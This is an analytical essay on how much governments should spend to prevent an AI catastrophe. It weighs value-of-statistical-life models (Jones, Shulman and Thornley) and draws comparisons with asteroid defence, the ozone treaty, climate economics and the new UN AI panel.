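The search cost only a few million dollars a year, which probably explains much of this success. The United States could easily benefit even if it paid for the whole search, and no industry profited from leaving asteroids undiscovered. Astronomers could also report exactly how many they had found, so voters and politicians could check on progress.

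Asteroid policy still has some of the usual problems. Congress became more interested after fragments of a comet struck Jupiter in 1994, leaving scars as wide as the Earth. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids at least 140 metres across by 2020, but did not provide enough money, and NASA had found fewer than half by the deadline. The earlier, cheaper stage of the search had gone much better.

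Protecting the ozone layer was more like limiting AI, because it meant restricting a profitable product. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks harmful sunlight. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs in 1987. Researchers did not confirm that CFCs had caused the hole until after the signing, so governments acted on a visible warning rather than proof.

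The Montreal Protocol addressed free-riding by restricting trade in CFCs with countries that didn't join, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay to phase out CFCs. Companies could also develop substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, stood to sell these and supported international limits in 1986.

Preventing an AI catastrophe has some of the same advantages. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, and they depend on specialised chips that governments can restrict, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted CFCs. Some of these companies have called for a slowdown. But advanced AI has no obvious substitute that would provide its benefits without the danger. Checking whether a model is safe is also harder than measuring CFC production.

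Agreement among experts may have mattered as much as money. The blog post *Experts and the politics of disaster prevention* suggests that governments neglect preparedness partly because the field has no generally recognised experts, though Mendelberg replied that such experts exist. Atmospheric scientists increasingly agreed about CFCs, and astronomers agree about orbits, but AI researchers disagree so much that a politician can find a respected one to support almost any budget.

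The ozone treaty also offered unusually large benefits for its cost. American government analysis from the late 1980s implied that cutting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits even if no other country acted, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Because the benefits were about 65 times the cost, the United States had no reason to wait for other countries. No estimate of the benefits of AI safety is as widely accepted.

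## How much spending on preventing AI catastrophe can be justified?

Governments already decide how much to spend on preventing deaths from car crashes, pollution and dangerous workplaces. A few economists and philosophers have applied the same method to AI and concluded that current spending is far too low. Their figures range from about $1 billion a year to more than a tenth of the American economy. Much of that range comes from different guesses about how much the spending would reduce the risk.

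### Pricing a small risk of death

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money a government uses to value preventing one expected death. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying this year, and each would pay $1,000 to remove it. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure is a price for small changes in risk, and using it doesn't require believing that a particular person's life is worth $10 million.

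Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* reports that American agencies estimate the value of a statistical life mainly from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs. The Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million.

The Stanford economist Charles Jones applied this price to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). At $10 million a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person (about $85,000). The spending would protect all the years a person has left, perhaps 40 or more, so it makes sense to spread the cost over several years. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, Jones suggests that spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate. This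 is what people would pay to eliminate the risk, and he adjusts it for how well the spending reduces that risk.

Jones also compares AI with Covid. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%, and many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. He admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In earlier work with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic, assuming a mortality rate of 0.44%.

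The comparison with Covid has other weaknesses. About 1.3 million Americans died even though the country gave up that output, so the death rate doesn't measure how many deaths this prevented. Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* points out that Covid killed identifiable people and that the cost of responding was fairly clear. With AI, the danger is more speculative and it is less obvious what to spend money on.

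### When to stop spending

In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and prevention. It then faces a single moment of danger, after which it either dies out or lives on. It should keep adding to prevention until the last dollar costs as much wellbeing today as it is expected to save later. This gives the condition

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on prevention, so the left side is prevention spending divided by consumption. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's rough value is 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The risk is the probability of extinction, which he sets at 1%. The value of life is measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption.

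Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. Since s is small, s/(1 − s) is almost the same as s, so the answer is about 1.8% of income.

Jones has varied both his confidence in this result and the inputs behind it. In a January 2025 draft, he called spending at least 1.8% of GDP "likely optimal", but by March he wrote only that it "could be optimal". In slides from July, he reached 1.8% again with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1%, then returned to the original inputs a month later. The answer stays the same if one input rises tenfold and the other falls tenfold, but these are very different claims about the world, and he has no data to decide between them.

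### The full model

The effectiveness of spending probably falls as spending rises, because people do the most useful things first. The full model allows for this. At baseline, there is a 1% chance of extinction after ten years, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which takes the risk from 1% to 0.75%. Another year's GDP would remove half of what was left, and so on. If g is total spending measured in years of GDP, the remaining risk is

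1% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5^g)

With these assumptions, Jones calculates that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That makes g equal to 1.58 and leaves a risk of 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
| --- | --- |
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
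| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Life valued at $5 million | 8.3% |
| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| Future people count as much as one more population | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the total, as in the row for 80%, because less money is needed. But the baseline result is much larger than 1.8% mainly because the full model treats spending as more effective. At the best level of spending, another 1% would lower the risk by 0.275% of its size, compared with 0.01% in the rough version.

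Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random. The risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of life from $5 million to $15 million. He repeated the exercise with some concern for future people, and with a risk of up to 10%.

| Result | Main simulation | Some concern for future people | Risk of up to 10% |
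| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average best spending, share of GDP a year | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which at least 1% is best | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |
| Runs in which zero is best | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |

The answer is zero when even the first dollar does too little good to be worth giving up. In the model, this happens roughly when

years × effectiveness × willingness to pay < 1

In this formula, effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, which is half at baseline. Willingness to pay is what people would give to eliminate the removable risk, about 60% of a year's GDP at baseline. This is less than the $100,000 in the rough calculation because money can remove only half of the risk and people will have fewer years left to lose when the danger comes. With ten years to spend the money, the product is 10 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3, well above 1. If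 the risk is only 0.1%, willingness to pay falls to 6% of a year's GDP, the product is 0.3, and the best amount to spend is zero.

### Charging for all ten years

The 15.8% figure is hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on a life. Giving up 15.8% of output per person, which is $85,000, costs each person about $13,400 a year, or $134,000 over ten years. In return, their risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Using consumption of $56,000 instead of output lowers the cost to $88,000, still more than twice the benefit. Even removing the entire 1% risk would be worth only $100,000, less than the $134,000 cost based on output.

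The cause appears to be a mismatch in Jones's March 2025 draft, whose equation counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of the lost consumption. Counting all ten years of lost consumption removes the number of years from the test for whether the best amount to spend is zero. At baseline, the product in that test is then 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best amount is zero. The same correction would make the best amount zero in more of the simulations.

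This weakens Jones's baseline result more than it weakens the general case for spending. If the risk is 5%, the lower of the survey medians he cites, the corrected equation gives about 8% of GDP a year with everything else unchanged. The rough calculation also still supports spending, but less of it. It measures the value of life in single years of consumption, so the 1.8% is a share of one year's GDP, to be spent once. Spread over ten years, that is about $56 billion a year, still many times what anyone spends now.

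In the abstract of the published chapter, Jones still claims that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most scenarios, but he places the danger in "the next decade or two" instead of the next decade. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion. Jones told him that he couldn't give the right number, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

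In slides from August 2025, Jones also defended a smaller sum, calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) repeats this figure and notes that the $100,000 calculation is incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending would be.

### A case based on people alive now

Shulman and Thornley also use the value of a statistical life, but they start with a list of things the American government could buy. They aim to show that ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations.

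They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. They draw on Ord's estimates to put the risk over the next 100 years at 10% from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war. Together these give a risk of about 17% for the century, or 1.85% for a decade. Someone alive during such a catastrophe would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in it, so the average American has about a 1% chance of dying this way within ten years, around ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

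The proposed measures include new vaccines, a network that checks wastewater for unfamiliar germs, arms control and research on AI safety. Shulman and Thornley expect them to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points (1 in 1,000).

For 330 million Americans, that reduction saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million each, the bottom of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume the government pays everything at the start and gets all the benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans alive today. With a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider more realistic, and more typical values for the other inputs, the benefits are over 20 times the cost.

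Most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion over the decade, or $1 billion a year, which is less than charitable funders alone expected to give in 2026. When Shulman and Thornley wrote, total spending on AI risk was below $100 million a year. Their method would support a larger sum if there were more good projects to fund, but their chapter is not evidence for spending $100 billion a year on AI risk, let alone 15.8% of GDP.

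On the same cautious assumptions, the $10 billion for AI is worth spending even if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by only about 1 in 65,000.

### Counting future generations

Longtermists, who are especially concerned with humanity's long-term future, have another reason to spend. Like Parfit, they count the loss of all later generations, which could be far worse than eight billion deaths.

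Counting the expected value of future lives can justify almost any cost. Suppose humanity's survival would lead to ten trillion more lives, each worth $10 million. Lowering the risk of extinction by one in a billion would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, which would justify spending up to $100 billion. A government that followed this reasoning would spend far more than its citizens wanted.

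Shulman and Thornley give examples of what a government might do if it always put future generations first. It could pay researchers large salaries to stay away from technologies with even a very small risk of catastrophe, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. To fund this, it would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks, and voters would soon remove it. Cost-benefit analysis avoids this problem because it starts from what citizens would pay for their own safety.

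A democracy can still spend something on the distant future if its citizens want to. If each American were willing to pay $5 a year for refuges that could help survivors of a catastrophe rebuild, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on them. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to persuade people to support such spending, and should not ask governments to spend more than people are willing to pay.

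The longtermist argument also depends on how high the risk of extinction remains after the present danger. If every century carried a 20% chance of extinction, humanity could expect to survive only about four more centuries, and there would be far fewer future people to save. A high risk now therefore helps the longtermist case only if the risk later falls, though it strengthens the case for protecting people alive today either way.

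### Several catastrophes at once

Jones's calculation covers only AI, though he says the same method would work for asteroids or climate change. In a 2015 paper, the economists Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed that assessing large catastrophes one at a time can be a mistake, because preventing all of them may not be worth the cost even if preventing each one on its own would be.

Each large project to prevent a catastrophe leaves people poorer, so paying for the next one hurts more. In Jones's model, the harm from losing one more dollar is proportional to 1/c², where c is consumption. Suppose three dangers each seemed to justify spending 15.8% of income. Paying for all three would take 47%, and by then losing another dollar would hurt about 3.6 times as much as it did at the start. Someone who worked out each budget separately would miss this. Martin and Pindyck solve this by comparing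 whole sets of projects and choosing the best set.

The value of preventing one catastrophe also depends on the risk of others. If a pandemic is likely to kill everyone in 20 years, avoiding an AI catastrophe 10 years from now gains only 10 more years of life. Preventing the pandemic would therefore make protection against AI more valuable. Jones thinks other existential risks are small enough to make little difference to his results.

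The problem is very small when budgets are small. Five programmes that each cost a third of 1% of income would together take under 2%, and giving up another dollar would then hurt only about 3% more than before. Martin and Pindyck's argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a plan to spend 15% of GDP on one danger, but not to reject spending $10 billion or even $100 billion.

Measures against the same danger can overlap too. Shulman and Thornley imagine a 1% risk from engineered germs. Either safer research or early detection alone would halve it, removing half a percentage point. If the government pays for early detection first, safer research then halves the remaining risk, removing only a quarter of a point. This is partly why they expect the benefits of further spending to fall steeply once governments have paid for the best projects.

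### What does the money buy?

Nobody has measured how much a dollar of AI safety spending lowers the risk of extinction. Lashkari put two question marks beside the 0.01 in Jones's rough calculation, and Jones ended his July slides by asking what evidence there is. Researchers can compare road deaths before and after a new safety rule, but an AI catastrophe has never happened, so they can't measure a research programme's effect in the same way.

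Assumptions about how much spending reduces risk differ widely. Jones's baseline formula implies that $400 billion would lower the risk of extinction by about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to reduce risk by at least 0.1 points, roughly 20 times as much, although their figure covers three dangers and most of the money would go to reducing pandemic risk.

The effect could even be negative. A commenter on the post by Impatient_Longtermist observed that many people who try to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of making it worse. For instance, a company might release a more powerful model sooner because it has a method for controlling models. If half of all projects help and half do equal harm, spending more on all of them has no net effect on the risk.

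One way to deal with this is to start with a budget and calculate how much it would have to lower the chance of extinction to be worth spending. The figures below value the life of each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States at $10 million. They leave out discounting and benefits to other countries.

| Spending each year for ten years | Fall in risk needed, percentage points | As odds |
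| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 0.0003 | 1 in 340,000 |
| $10 billion | 0.003 | 1 in 34,000 |
| $100 billion | 0.03 | 1 in 3,400 |
| $310 billion | 0.09 | 1 in 1,100 |

If the risk is 1%, a programme of $10 billion a year has to remove only about a three-hundredth of it to be justified. Someone who thinks the danger is real would need to be very pessimistic about research to reject that. At $310 billion a year, the programme would have to remove almost a tenth of the risk, which might be possible, but no one has shown that money can do it. Jones's $100 billion would have to cut the risk by 0.03 percentage points, but his own baseline formula gives a cut of only about 0.01.

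The early money could also pay for tests of which methods work. A government might fund several approaches, have independent teams try to make each one fail, and spend more on those that pass. These tests could identify methods that fail, though they would not show how likely extinction is.

### Can policy rest on these probabilities?

Estimates of the risk range from effectively zero to 99%, and the best amount to spend depends on the estimate. In a 2024 essay, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have neither past cases nor an accepted theory to work from. Good forecasters can't prove their skill here either, because success at predicting elections is weak evidence that someone can predict an event without precedent.

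Narayanan and Kapoor also object on democratic grounds. They argue that a government that imposes large costs owes its citizens reasons they can examine, and that a number based on someone's intuition does not give them such reasons.

Lashkari lists several biases that could affect AI researchers' answers to the surveys, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how questions are phrased. He quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who complained that the AI Impacts survey asked how much people should worry instead of carefully analysing the risks.

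Shulman and Thornley reply that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because spending is often justified as long as the risk exceeds some low value. Jones likewise assumes a risk of between 0% and 2% in his main simulation, well below the survey median of 5% or more. A government that refuses to choose a probability and spends nothing is still acting as if the risk were very small or nothing could be done about it.

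These replies work better for small sums than for large ones. Spending $1 billion a year passes the test at almost any probability that people in the debate defend, except those close to zero. But Jones's estimate of the justified spending is zero at a risk of 0.1% and 15.8% of GDP at 1%, and informed people disagree about which risk is closer to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies in full when the choice between those two amounts depends on the probability.

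Lashkari also mentions choosing the policy that does best under the worst probability that still seems plausible. This approach is meant for people who dislike not knowing the odds. But the most pessimistic credible expert's estimate would then determine the budget, so the government would have to decide who is credible, and the same dispute would return.

### Is extinction as bad as the sum of its deaths?

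Jones values the risk that everyone dies together by using the choices of workers who accept an extra $1,000 for a 1 in 10,000 chance of their own death. In *Existential AI risk*, her published comment on his work, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more in preventing an AI catastrophe, but questions using choices about small personal risks to value a risk to everyone.

Chevalier looked at asteroids to see what governments actually pay to avoid extinction. She estimates that the United States spent at most $3 billion on a programme that lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. For 340 million people, that is roughly 4,000 expected deaths avoided, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's benchmark for the same ten-year horizon is $7.5 million. Chevalier's estimate is rough because she had to guess how much the programme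 reduced the risk and assumed that each dollar reduced it equally.

If a life is valued at $0.75 million, avoiding a 1% risk is worth $7,500 a person instead of $100,000. That is still about $2.5 trillion for the whole country. A programme that cost $310 billion a year for ten years would have to lower the risk by 1.2 percentage points to justify its cost, which is impossible if the risk is only 1%. A programme that cost $10 billion a year over the same period would have to lower it by 0.04 points.

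Low spending on asteroid defence doesn't prove that people care little about extinction. Chevalier suggests that people may find unlikely events hard to judge, or that countries may leave others to pay. She cites a survey in which only 9% of Americans thought NASA should do no work on asteroid defence. If governments spend too little on asteroid defence, using that spending as a guide for AI would repeat the mistake.

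Adding up individual deaths may also put too low a price on extinction. It leaves out grief for other people, the loss of everything humanity has built and any value in future lives. But most people don't find extinction uniquely bad unless someone prompts them to think about the future, and some philosophers doubt that it would be bad at all. Adding up the individual risks at least gives a figure that people who disagree about this can understand.

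### Giving up the benefits of AI

Jones's model assumes that AI development continues whatever society spends on safety. But Lashkari notes that most of the proposals in one well-known list of safety measures would also affect development. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented his work, argues that the only known way to deal with superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically. He did not expect this to happen, because AI is too valuable.

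In 2024, Jones asked what one-time risk of extinction people should accept in return for economic growth of 10% a year. Someone for whom every doubling of income is equally good should accept a risk of up to 33%. If each doubling matters less than the last, the limit falls to 2% or below, because living longer is worth more than buying more things. The limit rises again, to about 25%, if AI also cures enough diseases to halve death rates, because people are then exchanging one risk of death for another.

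*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) found that people with the first set of preferences would give up at least 70% of their consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. A society with preferences more like the second set would either refuse to build such AI or give up almost everything to make it safe. These results assume the money would remove the risk entirely.

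Delaying AI would do less harm than giving it up for good, but the harm would still be large. About three million Americans die each year. If AI would halve that number, postponing it by a year would mean about 1.5 million more deaths. To save as many lives in expectation, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.44 percentage points. The threshold would be lower if we counted years of life instead of lives, because most people who die in a normal year are old. Someone who puts the risk at 10% could easily think a year of safety work would lower it by that much. If the risk is 1%, the delay would have to remove nearly half of it.

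Spending on research avoids much of this conflict. Shulman and Thornley's list for AI includes research on how to make powerful systems do what people intend and on how those systems reach decisions. Neither requires companies to stop work on AI. If the research succeeds, it may let companies release useful systems sooner. A government that finds a serious danger would still have to decide whether to hold those systems back.

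### How fast could the money be spent?

Even if $310 billion a year were worth spending, nobody could spend it well next year. It would pay for 310,000 researchers at $1 million each, far more than work on AI safety now. Funders would have to lower their standards, and some companies would relabel ordinary product work as safety to get the money. DT Next's *Future-proofing* notes that Jones doesn't say how to use such a sum. It suggests spending the money on salaries for scientists, lawyers and diplomats, and on a lot of computing power.

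A government could spend money faster on computing power than on hiring. A public laboratory studying the most advanced models could easily spend billions on chips. A government could also help the field grow by promising funding that rises over several years, which would give universities time to train people and researchers a reason to change subjects. But Jones's model spreads spending evenly over the decade, so it doesn't account for a slow start.

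The limit applies to grants and salaries more than to prevention as a whole, because a company can hold back a risky model without hiring more researchers. Jones has suggested taxing the chips used for AI and giving the revenue to safety research. The tax would raise money the field could use as it grew, and would slow AI development somewhat in the meantime.

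## Does the comparison with climate change support spending on AI risk?

Economists were trying to put a price on climate change, an uncertain global danger, long before anyone did so for AI. The world now spends heavily on climate change, and people who want more money for AI safety often cite this as a precedent. They use it to make several arguments, some better than others.

### Four arguments

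The simplest argument for spending on AI risk is consistency. In *Will AI be the risk we chose not to see?*, Stéphane Chatonsky (2026) says that humanity has identified two risks to civilisation but takes only one seriously. He contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars spent on climate change with a few underfunded AI safety institutes and a research community that would fit in one conference hall. He attributes the difference to "the path of least resistance" rather than to any principle.

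Two dangers of the same size don't necessarily deserve the same budget, because a dollar may do more good against one than the other. Total spending on each is also hard to compare. Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* points out that much of the money spent on climate change replaces what people would otherwise have spent on fossil fuels and older equipment. A wind farm lowers emissions but also supplies electricity that a country would have bought anyway, while research on controlling AI may not replace any other purchase.

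Others point to the time lost on climate change. The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, in *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, recalls that deniers first said the planet wasn't warming, then that people weren't the cause, then that it wouldn't be so bad, and finally that it was China's fault and too expensive to fix. He thinks AI sceptics have retreated in the same way, from calling chatbots parrots to calling the industry a financial bubble. He warns that with AI "we have much less time to prepare".

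Early warnings about climate change turned out to be right, but other early warnings have been wrong. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the following decade, but famines killed far fewer. The sceptics Bregman criticises mainly doubted what AI could do, and they were wrong about much of it. But someone can accept that AI is very capable and still expect people to keep it under control. Bregman opposes a moratorium. He wants better-funded government institutes and international agreements, but he also wants more data centres in Europe, which fits poorly with the comparison to climate change.

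A third group treats prevention as insurance. An article in Resources, the magazine of an American institute for environmental economics, calls AI "climate change on steroids". It argues that even a small chance of disaster justifies strong policies, especially for AI, because the danger could arrive within years. The insurance argument comes from a long debate among climate economists.

Finally, Chatonsky argues that the United Nations should sponsor a scientific panel on AI, "modelled deliberately on the IPCC", the body that reviews climate science for governments.

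### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate change for the British government. He estimated that unchecked warming would do as much harm as losing at least 5% of the world's output every year, forever, and perhaps 20% or more. He estimated that preventing the worst of it would cost about 1% of output a year.

Stern's figures allow a rough test of the consistency argument. A certain loss of 5% of output is equal in expectation to a 5% chance of losing all of it, and 5% is at the low end of the survey medians for AI. Someone who accepts both numbers should be willing to spend 1% of output a year on AI risk, provided the money removes at least a fifth of the risk. The required reduction would be smaller if the calculation also counted the value people put on their own lives. But nobody knows what would remove a fifth of the risk from AI, whereas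 Stern could estimate the cost of measures such as wind turbines and insulation.

Much of Stern's case depended on how he weighed the future. Economists often calculate the discount rate like this:

discount rate = impatience + growth × how fast extra money loses its value

Impatience here means caring less about a harm only because it comes later. Growth matters because it will make people richer, so they will miss a lost dollar less. If the last number is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if it is 2, a quarter as much.

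| | Impatience | Growth | How fast extra money loses its value | Discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern | 0.1% | 1.3% | 1 | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2% | 2 | 5.5% |

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won a Nobel prize for his work on climate change, objected that Stern's discount rate was far below the returns people expect from other investments. He found that at a higher rate, governments should begin with modest cuts in emissions and make deeper ones later.

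Suppose a measure costs $300 billion now and prevents a loss of $1 trillion. If the loss is 50 years away, preventing it is worth about $500 billion today at Stern's discount rate of 1.4% a year, but only about $70 billion at Nordhaus's rate of 5.5%, so the measure is a good investment only at Stern's rate. If the loss is 10 years away, preventing it is worth about $870 billion at Stern's rate and $590 billion at Nordhaus's, so the measure is a good investment at either rate.

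The dispute therefore matters much less to people who expect an AI catastrophe within a decade or so, and even less when they are counting deaths. Most of Nordhaus's 5.5% discount rate reflects his expectation that people will be richer, which is no reason to care less about their lives. At only the 1.5% he includes for impatience, a death ten years away keeps 86% of its weight. People who expect the danger in 50 years still have to choose between the two economists' rates, at least for losses of money.

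People who agreed on the discount rate could still disagree about the budget for AI. Switching from one rate to the other changes the weight of a loss ten years away by a factor of about 1.5. Raising the probability of catastrophe from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the expected loss by 100, and informed people defend estimates that are even further apart.

Stern thought the only good reason for impatience was that later generations might never exist, so his 0.1% is a yearly chance that humanity dies out. Over a century this adds up to almost 10%, which he acknowledged might seem high. He used the figure only to give future harm slightly less weight. In the most influential report on the cost of climate change, Stern thus assumed a sizeable risk of extinction but did not estimate the value of reducing it.

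### Fat tails

The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman suggested that Stern might be right for the wrong reasons. He worried more about the small chance of extreme warming than about the most likely amount.

How much that small chance matters depends on how quickly probabilities fall as outcomes get worse. In an invented example, an outcome twice as harmful is a tenth as likely in the thin-tailed case and half as likely in the fat-tailed case.

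| Harm | Thin tail: probability | Thin tail: expected loss | Fat tail: probability | Fat tail: expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | 0.1 | 10% | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.02 | 5% | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 0.004 | 2.5% | 0.1 |
| 8 | 0.01% | 0.0008 | 1.25% | 0.1 |

The expected losses in the thin-tailed case never total more than 0.125, however many rows we add, so leaving out the worst outcomes makes little difference. In the fat-tailed case, every new row adds another 0.1, and the total has no limit. In a 2009 paper, Weitzman showed that, under certain assumptions, a society facing a fat tail should give up almost all its income to avoid it, a result he called the dismal theorem. He also listed other dangers that might need the same treatment, including asteroids, pandemics and runaway computer systems.

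Nordhaus replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions, including that harm grows without limit as people's income falls towards zero. Under that assumption, a society should also pay almost anything to avoid a vanishingly small chance of an asteroid strike, a conclusion few people would accept.

The case for insurance is weaker for AI, because extinction is the worst outcome in the table and so limits the possible loss. At $10 million a life, the deaths of all 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3,400 trillion. Because that loss is finite, the value of preventing it depends on its probability. Removing a 1 in 10,000 risk would be worth $340 billion, and removing a 1 in 100 million risk would be worth $34 million. Someone who thinks catastrophe is very unlikely can still have a good reason to pay something to prevent it, but not to pay an unlimited amount.

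AI safety research also differs from insurance. An insurer promises a stated sum after a loss, but nobody has tested whether the research would prevent or limit a catastrophe. Weitzman's argument about climate change was stronger on this point, because physics leaves little doubt that lower emissions reduce the chance of extreme warming. A badly chosen precaution could also cause a catastrophe itself, as Wiener warned.

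### A climate panel for AI

The IPCC, founded in 1988, relies on unpaid scientists to review published studies and does no research of its own, so a counterpart for AI would cost very little. A full round of IPCC reports takes six or seven years, and governments approve the main summaries line by line. If an AI counterpart increased spending on prevention, it would do so indirectly, by giving governments a set of facts they had already accepted.

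The United Nations had created something like this before Chatonsky published his essay on 26 June 2026. Its scientific panel on AI first met in March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. The panel has 40 members from 37 countries, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* adds that members serve three-year terms, independent of governments and companies, and that the panel will publish a fuller report in 2027. Chatonsky wants more, including an assessment perhaps every six months, shared tests for dangerous abilities and protection for researchers who raise the alarm.

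Tony Oweke, who once represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, discusses the new panel in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He thinks such bodies lose their authority if they neglect either scientific independence or political legitimacy.

The UN panel includes a finding only if its members broadly agree on it, which makes its conclusions hard to dismiss but also keeps them general. Maria Ressa, one of its two chairs, summed them up by saying that the pace is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. People with very different estimates of the risk could all accept that, as they could the 2023 statement on extinction. Because it works by consensus, the panel will struggle to supply the probability that a calculation like Jones's needs. Waiting for agreement is also risky, because clear evidence may arrive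 only after the chance to act has passed, as the panel warns in a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

Access to evidence is another problem. Public weather stations and satellites supply much of the climate data, while companies own the most advanced AI models. The Standard reports that most countries lack the expertise to assess those models.

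Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of institution in July 2026, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He modelled it on FINRA, the industry-funded body that polices Wall Street under government supervision. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. If the tests worked well, models would later have to pass them before being deployed in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown.

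A watchdog like this would produce new evidence, which the IPCC does not. The companies would fund the watchdog, so no legislature would have to, but it would then depend on the companies it judged. Hassabis proposes a board with a majority of independent members, which may not be enough to solve that problem.

### Comparing the two risks

The comparison with climate change is limited because the two dangers differ in ways that affect how much prevention is worth.

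| | Climate change | Advanced AI | Effect on the case for spending |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence | Long records of warming and emissions | No agreed measure of the danger | Weakens it |
| Scientific agreement | Near-unanimous on the cause | Estimates from near zero to 99% | Weakens it |
| Number of actors | Billions of emitters | A few companies and perhaps 20 states | Strengthens it |
| Speed | Decades to centuries | Possibly years | Both |
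| Benefits given up | Cheap energy, with substitutes | Possibly cures and faster growth | Weakens the case for a slowdown |
| Known remedies | Clean energy | Disputed | Weakens it, except for research |
| Reversibility | Partly irreversible | Irreversible at worst | Strengthens it |

Bregman's counterpart to the rising curve of carbon dioxide is a graph of METR's estimates of how long a coding task AI can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. He says this grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 12 hours in early 2026. But the graph measures ability, and nobody has a formula for converting hours of coding into a probability of catastrophe. Success is also hard to measure because, as Second Thoughts notes, it may consist of another year in which nothing terrible happened. A government can estimate the emissions avoided per dollar spent on solar panels, but it has much less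 evidence of what its money achieves when it funds AI safety research.

AI researchers agree less about the risk than climate scientists do today, but climate science was also less settled in 1990. In its first report that year, the IPCC thought scientists would probably need another decade or more to detect the human effect on the climate beyond doubt. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992 anyway, which is a precedent for acting early on an unsettled risk. However, the treaty committed them to little spending because it didn't bind them to particular cuts.

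The small number of AI developers is probably the most encouraging difference. *Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by a climate campaigner from the summer of 2026, suggests that it might make AI the easier problem to solve. Many AI developers also admit there is a danger, which few people in the fossil fuel industry did for much of the climate movement's history. But the small number of developers is a better argument for rules than for large budgets, because inspecting a handful of companies costs little. The advantage also may not last. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, dangerous abilities could exist in open-source models, which anyone can download, beyond the control of any government.

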